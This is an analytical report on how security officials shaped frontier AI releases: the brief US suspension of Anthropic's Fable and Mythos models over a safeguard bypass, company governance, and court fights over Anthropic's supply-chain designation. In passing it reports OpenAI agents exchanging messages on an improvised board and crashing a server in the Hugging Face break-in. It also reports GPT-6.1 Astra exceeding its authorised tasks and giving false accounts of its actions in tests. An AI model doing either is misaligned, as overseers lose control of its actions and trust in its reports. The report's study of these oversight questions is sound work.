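The administration mainly argued that Fable's safeguards could fail and that Anthropic would not take this seriously. According to Fortune, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem and that the government had acted reluctantly. Anthropic denies refusing. It says officials described the danger only verbally and the letter contained no details, which would have made it hard to fix anything in 90 minutes.

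Another reason for the White House's action was its suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said nobody had raised this during the talks about Fable. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. By that reasoning, fixing Fable's safeguards would not have been enough on its own.

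Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same things. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, matched the findings in Amazon's report, and that even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 reproduced the most advanced result. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, called the government's response "way out of line" with Amazon's report. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but other cybersecurity experts also said in an open letter that rival models could do the same things.

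The comparison answers the claim that Amazon's results were themselves dangerous well, but it is a less complete answer to the worry about what else might get past the safeguards. Bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards exposes only GPT-5.5's abilities, whereas bypassing Fable's could expose those of Mythos. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as threats because they fell short of Mythos. To justify the order this way, though, officials needed some evidence that the method reached Mythos's stronger abilities. Fox Business reported that it did, but Anthropic denies this and says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Only Anthropic has reported the researchers' assessment, but if it is accurate, the reported weakness alone was a poor reason to withdraw the model.

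Uren criticises both sides. He argues that phone calls from Amazon's chief executive are a bad way to manage national security risks, but that a company already on a Pentagon blacklist should have agreed at once to re-examine its safeguards. The second point seems right as advice about handling this administration, but it doesn't help establish whether the model was unsafe.

### What Anthropic gave up

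Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. The next day they met researchers from CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office at the Commerce Department, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026). By Tuesday the talks had stalled. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough, and that Anthropic then made more changes.

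On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to about 100 American companies and federal agencies. Restoring it before Fable is consistent with staged release, since the government knew who would be using it. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

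Lutnick's stated reason for lifting the ban was that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", in a letter quoted by Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific:

- A new classifier blocks the method Amazon reported in over 99% of cases. It also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.
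- For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, government testers get earlier and wider access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's staff working alongside them.
- Anthropic will tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test its fixes, and show them its threat reports before publication. It will also join the clearinghouse for software flaws that became Gold Eagle.
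- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide computing power for government tests.

Anthropic described the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The classifier is the clearest concession, because the company added it while maintaining that the behaviour it blocks was routine defensive work.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Jailbreaks would be scored on how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to find. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would give officials a published reason to leave such a model online next time, provided they accepted the company's scoring.

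Anthropic had strong reasons to settle even if it thought the order was wrong. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the risk of the government switching off Anthropic's models at will could have hindered the sale.

### OpenAI's turn

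On Friday 26 June, the day access to Mythos 5 was partly restored, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been unable to follow Anthropic's negotiations and was holding daily technical talks with officials about its own model.

Altman disliked losing the open launch he had planned, and OpenAI did not want such arrangements to become permanent. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a written procedure. Anthropic had said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

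The action against Anthropic probably made OpenAI more willing to agree, as follows from Conner's argument about licensing. An official had also said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. But the executive order already provided for early access by trusted partners, so officials might have asked OpenAI for a limited launch even if Fable had never gone offline. OpenAI also had an easier choice than Anthropic because it could restrict its model before the public started using it.

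### What part did security officials play?

The suspension easily passes the test for influence if the government is treated as a single actor. The Commerce Department had the legal power, officials first asked for a withdrawal and then forced one, and customers lost a model they had been using that afternoon. Anthropic had already released the model, so we know what it would have done without the government's intervention. Its leaders publicly disagreed with the order, and a shortage of chips would not explain a shutdown within five hours of the letter.

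The test is much harder to apply to the NSA. If the *Post* is right, the agency tried and failed to get export controls before the launch, and the government imposed them only after Amazon's warning. Gizmodo's interpretation is that the decision was already prepared and Amazon's report was the final trigger. It also points out that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the *Post*, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about an anonymously sourced story that makes Amazon look less responsible. On either reading, the NSA's request was not enough by itself.

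eWeek gives the agency a more decisive part. In its account, the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's finding, and acted once the NSA had concluded that Fable's safeguards could be stripped away. This would make the NSA's opinion something close to a condition for the order. But eWeek does not identify its source, and the US official who told Axios about government tests did not name the agency that ran them.

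The NSA was using Mythos in April despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, according to Axios. On 11 June, the day Jassy spoke to Bessent, a report circulated that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told a senator that Mythos got into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. TechSpot treats this as a turning point in the affair. Retellings exaggerated the remark, which was about an exercise by friendly testers, but it could help explain why officials worried about their own networks.

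The best evidence of the NSA's influence comes from the settlement. If the NSA and CAISI rejected Anthropic's first changes and the company then made more, their judgement led to a change in a public model's safeguard and probably prolonged the suspension. But CAISI might have been able to do this without the NSA. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the former White House adviser Dean Ball said that CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the period. That seems to conflict with the accounts of CAISI testing Anthropic's fixes, unless the tests were an exception. If Ball is right, the NSA's opinion probably had more influence.

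Less is known about the Pentagon's role. Axios reported on 27 June that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable's return, although other agencies were satisfied. The controls ended three days later, so either both agreed or somebody overruled them. Sacks denied that the earlier contract dispute had anything to do with the order. Officials also planned a meeting between Anthropic and the CIA about complying with the executive order, but its outcome is not public.

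Trump and his economic and cyber officials are therefore the people best documented as making the decision. Security specialists played a significant part, since Cairncross is a security official and the Amazon researchers who found the weakness were doing security work. But some of these specialists worked for a rival company, and the evidence that soldiers and intelligence officers were involved is weaker.

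Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the analysis behind the order, as Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*. That analysis would show whether Commerce relied on an NSA finding, on Amazon's report or on neither. An NSA request for export controls dated before 9 June would confirm that the agency sought them, and notes of the White House discussions on 12 June could show whether anyone cited the request. Each agency's written approval and the successive versions of the classifier would help explain the settlement. If CAISI had accepted a version that the NSA then refused, the NSA would be responsible for the final safeguards.

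## Can directors, chief executives and employees resist or overrule security influence?

The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5, which left hardly any time to consult a board. Most release decisions take weeks, however, so directors and even employees may be able to object to what security officials or specialists want. Whether they succeed depends on whether they see the evidence, including any that is classified, whether they have the right to decide, and the consequences of refusing.

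### Who approves a release

The four largest American developers with published safety frameworks divide formal authority roughly as follows.

| Company | Who approves a release | Who else can delay it | Who can remove the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive, or someone he designates | The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The company's board, whose directors the foundation appoints and can remove |
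| Anthropic | The chief executive, after the Responsible Scaling Officer has reviewed the risks | The board | The board, most of which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects |
| Google DeepMind | Google executives, after internal safety councils have reviewed the evidence | The chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent | Alphabet's board, which Google's founders can control with their votes |
| Microsoft | The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The chief executive | The chief executive, whom the board can dismiss |

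At all four companies, specialists make recommendations and an executive decides. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is unusually explicit about this. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, choose its chair, and may decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A former intelligence officer in the group who wanted a delay would have to persuade Sam Altman or his delegate. The group also could not stop a chief executive who gave in too easily to a government official.

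Chief executives can resist security and defence officials, as Dario Amodei did when he refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and lost it as a customer. It is less clear who can stop a chief executive who agrees with those officials.

### OpenAI's committee

On paper, the strongest check on a release at any of the four companies is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) created the committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the board, and Altman was a member. That September, OpenAI turned it into an oversight committee without Altman and gave it, along with the full board, authority to delay a launch. A year later, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's powers a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. The committee is now part of the nonprofit foundation and can require changes to a model or halt its release. Its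 chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that its concerns range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

In 2024 the members were Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo (who runs the question-and-answer site Quora) and Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony). An up-to-date list is hard to find, but Nakasone was apparently still a member in June 2026, and Kolter and Paul Christiano were members that September.

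The committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data before a final review had held up other models. He also said the company had not pushed back.

Nakasone joined in June 2024, so he was probably a member on both occasions. That makes Kolter's testimony the best evidence so far that a body with a former NSA director on it has changed release dates. It does not show that Nakasone asked for either delay, because Kolter did not say which models were involved or who was worried about them. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays they would accept anyway.

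The committee's access to information looks much weaker than its legal powers. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. According to the coalition's account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May 2026 when they crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company resumed its hacking tests three days later. It is not known whether anyone told the committee about any of this before the break-in. It is also not known whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, because the company has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

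Classified information makes security influence harder to resist. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI has not disclosed which committee members hold clearances. If only Nakasone does, his colleagues would have to rely on him or the government to tell them how seriously to take a secret finding. He would then have much more influence than his single vote gives him.

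The same document allows the chief information security officer, among others, to propose changes to it. Material changes then go to the committee for oversight. A security chief can therefore shape many later releases by getting a rule changed once, as in the version of the Larch example where the security chief had written the 60% threshold.

### The 2026 reviews

In the safety reviews it described in November 2026, OpenAI weighs its protections differently at each stage. During research, it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it can't yet count on the model to behave well. As more people gain access, the model's own behaviour and the controls built around it matter more.

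The review before staff use matters for the committee because outsiders rarely learn about internal use. But OpenAI says only that its safety group "may" review these decisions and that the committee oversees them, so it isn't clear how many reach either body. Fewer people may also be preparing the evidence. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and divided the work among other groups. That entry is an AI-written summary, so it needs confirmation.

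OpenAI has stopped at least one launch since the break-in. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In tests, the model went beyond its authorised tasks and sometimes gave a false account of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave similar reasons in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). Neither article identifies who made the decision. The problem was the model's own conduct, not theft or foreign misuse, so there is little reason to attribute the decision to people from defence.

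On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models from inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not findings because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that Altman had promised them the same access as employees. The organisations' first assessments concern the models and their safeguards, so they are unlikely to reveal whether an official has asked for a delay.

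### What it costs a board to refuse

Delaying a launch or pausing research is expensive, but a company can survive it. OpenAI says its stricter security after the break-in brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Dismissing a chief executive can do the company far more damage.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, so the board could not keep the company together without him. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

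The foundation's directors have the same kind of right today, but almost all of them also sit on the company's board, so using it would mean overruling a board they belong to.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's most distinctive check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023, Anthropic described it as an independent body of five people who would choose some of its directors at first and eventually most of them. When Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined the trust, Anthropic said that trustees hold no shares and receive no part of the profits.

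The trust can also remove the directors it elects, but it cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If security officials had too much influence over a release, the trustees would first have to find out. They might then have to replace several directors and wait for the new board to act, and by then the model would probably be public. The trust is better suited to deciding what kind of people lead Anthropic over several years.

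The October 2026 filing for Anthropic's share sale gives the seven co-founders even more lasting power. They jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use that share. If a simple majority is enough, four founders can outvote all public shareholders combined. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the special share disappears after a 450-day transition, which begins once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days in a row.

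Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Management will also help choose its own overseers. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on the board's nominating committee, which Nasdaq rules would normally reserve for independent directors.

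This structure protects Anthropic well against investors who want a faster launch or more military revenue, but much less against a government that can take the company's models offline. It also means an official needs to persuade very few people. If the founders came to share the NSA's view of a model, public shareholders could do nothing and the trust could act only slowly.

Google DeepMind has no comparable trust or foundation above it. It spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025, so together they could replace its board. Microsoft has no dominant shareholder. Its directors could overrule its executives on a release, but a single model is a small part of Microsoft's business, so the directors presumably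 seldom hear about one before launch.

### When the overseer is a former official

A director who once ran an intelligence agency may have to judge that agency's advice. Long service can make someone more inclined to trust former colleagues but also harder to mislead. Nakasone, a former NSA director, would probably recognise a weak argument from the agency faster than anyone else on OpenAI's committee.

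Conflict-of-interest rules don't deal well with directors' ties to their former agencies because the rules mostly concern money. Delaware law, which covers Anthropic and Alphabet, sets out how disinterested directors can approve a deal in which a colleague has a financial interest. A retired general's trust in the NSA's judgement is not a financial interest. The attorneys general required OpenAI to adopt conflict-of-interest policies, to have a majority of independent directors on the company's board, and to give directors who serve on both the nonprofit and company boards annual training on their duties to each. But the board decides which outside ties compromise a director's independence. Not For Private Gain points out that two recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. No published rule at any of the four companies appears to require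 former officials to step aside when their old agency is involved.

Christiano's case is the clearest example of recusal, which means staying out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation says in a footnote to its announcement that in his government role at CAISI, he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects CAISI from OpenAI's influence and should reassure rivals who don't want an OpenAI director seeing their test results, but it also means CAISI loses an expert evaluator.

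The footnote covers only his government role, so it doesn't commit him to leave the room when the OpenAI committee discusses a CAISI finding. His knowledge of how CAISI works would be useful there, but he might find it awkward to recommend ignoring his other employer.

If Nakasone had to withdraw from every decision involving the NSA, the committee could lose the only member able to question a classified claim. It seems better to let him explain the evidence and answer questions, then have him leave before the others vote. The company could also record every contact between its directors and serving officials about an unreleased model, and publish the number even if the contents had to stay secret.

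A mix of backgrounds helps only if the other members can evaluate the security argument. Three directors from business and law can outvote a general, but they may not want to if they can't follow the evidence. Under Hickson's theory, a second expert with a different career, such as an academic cryptographer with a clearance, would reduce the general's power by making him easier to replace. Christiano partly fills that role on AI, though not on espionage. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. It also asks people to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify, not by his presence on the board.

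### Project Maven and after

Employees have no vote on a release, but they can resign or publicise a decision they dislike. Their best-known success came in 2018 at Google, which was supplying AI for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone footage project. In April the *New York Times* published a letter in which more than 3,000 employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to pull Google out of the project and promise never to build technology for war. The number of signatories later passed 4,000, about 5% of the staff, and roughly a dozen people resigned.

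On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later, Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. He also said Google would keep working with the military in other areas.

Google dropped both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Protesting had also become riskier for staff. In 2024 Google had dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

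The next large protest involved employees at two companies. In late February 2026, more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 at OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the terms that Anthropic was refusing. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day or so. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March, saying that the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and autonomous weapons. In April, more than 500 Google employees asked Pichai to keep the company out of classified military work, and news of Google's classified agreement broke the same week.

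OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms after the backlash. Employees may have contributed to the change, but customers and journalists were complaining at the same time.

### Why Maven was different

The size of the contract explains little. Maven was worth at least $9 million to Google when Alphabet's annual revenue was about $110 billion. The 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, when annual revenue was about $400 billion. Google could easily have done without either. Internal emails from 2018 suggested that Maven might grow to $250 million a year, though, so leaders then were arguably giving up more than the contract itself was worth.

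The consequences of refusing had changed much more. In 2018 the Pentagon was disappointed with Google but did not punish it. By April 2026 every supplier had seen the government declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. A Google executive who might once have given up a small contract to keep good engineers now had to consider whether the government would retaliate against the whole company.

Rival suppliers also weakened the protesters' position. After Google left Maven, other companies took over the work, so the protest changed what Google did much more than what the military did. In 2026 several developers were ready to take any contract that one of them refused. The letter from employees at two companies was a sensible response, since the Pentagon would have found it much harder to get around a refusal by all the suppliers. But a few hundred signatures were well under 1% of Alphabet's workforce.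 At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, over 90% of the staff were prepared to leave, and another employer was ready to hire them.

Leaders' own opinions probably mattered too. In 2018, Google's leadership was uneasy about Maven and had no public position to defend. By 2026 it had explained why it wanted national security work, so the letter's signers were asking it to reverse a considered position.

Secrecy makes protest harder because employees can't object to something they don't know about. Maven's staff knew what the software did and told colleagues, but few people at Google can see what the military does with a model on a classified network. Microsoft's experience suggests that evidence can make a big difference. In 2019 employees asked the company to cancel a $480 million contract for military headsets, and chief executive Satya Nadella refused. Other employees campaigned for many months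 against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company investigated and withdrew some services from the unit the following month.

All these protests were about who would use a technology and for what, rather than about a security official pressing for a change to a public launch. Most employees would never hear of such pressure. OpenAI does let staff request a summary of a model's test results and the safety group's recommendation, but it may withhold highly sensitive information, which would probably include the most important part in a case involving intelligence agencies.

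### When leaders ignore good security advice

Overruling security specialists can do harm. The best-documented case at one of these companies involves ordinary software. In June 2024 ProPublica reported that Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer who had previously worked for the Defense Department, had found a flaw in the company's login software that let intruders impersonate legitimate users. He urged colleagues for years to fix it. Harris said a manager worried that admitting the flaw would hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a very large government cloud contract. Harris left in 2020, and Russian hackers exploited the flaw in the SolarWinds attacks, whose victims included the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons.

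Microsoft ignored an employee who had worked in defence and was right about a threat to the government, partly to win government business. The number of former officials it employed would therefore have been a poor guide to how much security advice influenced its decisions.

The evidence about AI models is less conclusive. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date that May. Staff received invitations to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch was stressful for its safety teams. The tests did not find the model too dangerous to release, so leaders rushed the safety advice but did not overrule it.

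The Hugging Face break-in followed a different kind of failure. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Managers who followed that advice were deferring to their specialists. OpenAI had no one that week with enough knowledge and authority to tell the specialists they were wrong.

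## What can courts, legislatures and public disclosure check?

People outside a company can sometimes do what nobody inside it has the authority to do. Judges can cancel a government order, legislators can change the rules, and journalists can force agencies to publish documents. The hardest test of the courts so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Two courts considered largely the same events and reached opposite results.

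### Two designations, two courts

On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. One, section 3252 of Title 10, is a narrow 2011 statute about defence suppliers, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers purchasing across the government, and Congress required challenges to some decisions under it to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to file two lawsuits, which it did on 9 March.

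Anthropic's California case also challenged President Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors boycott the company. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked these measures and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The injunction was to last until she decided the whole case. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers.

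### Lin's August ruling

Lin decided the case on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that a company claiming retaliation must prove that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. The test for influence over a release also depends on what would have happened without that influence.

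The government argued that it would have made the same designation because Anthropic refused its contract terms, even if the company had kept quiet. Lin found that the evidence suggested otherwise. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody had recorded a supply chain concern before the dispute became public. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, who listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. Two days after the date on the memo, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

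The evidence also contradicted the memo's technical argument. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a model already installed there or shut it down. To change anything, it has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The concern that a company can switch off a model it hosts therefore doesn't apply to Claude on those systems. The government then relied on the risk that Anthropic might hide something in a future version, but it conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model.

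Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by punishing the company without first disclosing the reasons and letting it reply. Advance notice can be dangerous, for example when it would give a terrorist group time to move its money, but the government showed no such urgency here.

Lin also read Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, as covering hidden attacks and not openly stated contract terms. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she found no specific reason to suspect sabotage.

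The Pentagon also broke its own procedure. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, whose job is research and engineering, wrote it instead. He said that a reorganisation had given his office the task, but nobody had changed the rule. The process therefore lacked the safeguard of a security specialist's opinion and relied on a political appointee with a stake in the outcome. An intelligence official with no part in the negotiations might have reached the same conclusion, but would probably have explained better how the sabotage would work.

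Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she cleared several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. The Pentagon also remained free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

### The appeals court's answer

In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In its *Order* (2026), the court weighed the harm to each side without deciding who was right. It found that Anthropic's losses were mainly financial, and it used Amodei's public reassurance that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers against the company. A suspension, on the other hand, would have made the military keep an unwanted supplier of important technology during a war. But the judges called Anthropic's challenge substantial and agreed to hear it quickly.

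At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the main legal difference is whether the supplier's motive matters. The majority did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or her finding that Anthropic had none. It held that the 2018 act has no such requirement, so a well-meaning supplier can be a risk if its product might fail when soldiers need it. Henderson thought both laws required malice.

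The two courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and an objection by Anthropic to a possible military operation. In Lin's account, the first incident involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The second came from a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. There is very little evidence of sabotage in either incident, but a judge who asks only whether Hegseth could reasonably worry about reliability can find enough in them.

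Anthropic raised free speech and due process claims in both courts and won on both claims in only one, so different statutes cannot fully explain why the courts disagreed. They disagreed partly because Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, which went far beyond protecting military systems and so looked more like punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work. Its deference to the government probably explains the rest. Steptoe notes that the majority asked only whether the decision was reasonable and, because national security was at stake, resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour.

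The majority's reasoning could reach many other companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Every developer trains its own models and can update them, so this part of the test covers them all. The majority also relied on Anthropic's conduct, so a company that wants to avoid designation now has good reason to raise no objections and let its model refuse very little.

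The same law firm points out that the government needed to win only once to create risks for everyone involved. Lin's ruling removed one designation, but contractors that use Claude in Pentagon work must still deal with the other.

### What is still on appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case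 Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small basis for a prediction.

The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction. In August that appeal was on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Seventeen former national security officials have sided with Anthropic in the request for a rehearing. They include Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that no company can keep a safety promise if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. Their support suggests that some people with security careers want the Pentagon to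 have less power over a company's safeguards, and a court can hear from them without the company hiring them.

### Could a company challenge an export control order?

Neither lawsuit concerned the release of a model. The Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June did concern release, but Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and nobody else is known to have challenged the order in court.

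Such a case would be harder to win than the one before Lin. Anthropic won partly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges cancel agency decisions that are arbitrary or break the agency's rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from that kind of review. A company could still argue that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution.

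A retaliation claim would need evidence like Michael's memo. Sacks has denied any link between the contract dispute and the June order, and officials could cite Amazon's warning as the reason for the order. Lin's March injunction was in force at the time of the order, and Commerce was a defendant in the case, but the injunction allowed any lawful action the government could have taken before the dispute.

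The other constitutional argument is that a model is a form of speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the rules restrained speech, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules. Bernstein wanted to publish code that people could read, whereas Fable was a service running on Anthropic's computers, and a court might well see access to it as ordinary commerce. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights would have a better free speech argument.

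The case might end before a court ruled on any of these arguments. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, and once an order is lifted, a judge will usually dismiss the case unless the company can show that the same thing is likely to happen again.

### What Congress could change

The Commerce Department created CAISI without a statute, so a new secretary can shrink, redirect or close it. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act and a House committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Both bills would have given the body a legal basis while keeping its tests voluntary, but neither became law before that Congress ended.

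A statute could protect CAISI's budget, make it report to Congress and give it a fixed role beside the NSA. Such a statute would not by itself restrain security officials, and some bills would give them more power. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to join a testing programme at the Energy Department, the NNSA's parent department, before releasing an advanced model. It would fine those that didn't at least $1 million a day. The bill would replace informal pressure with a legal duty that companies could at least read in advance and contest.

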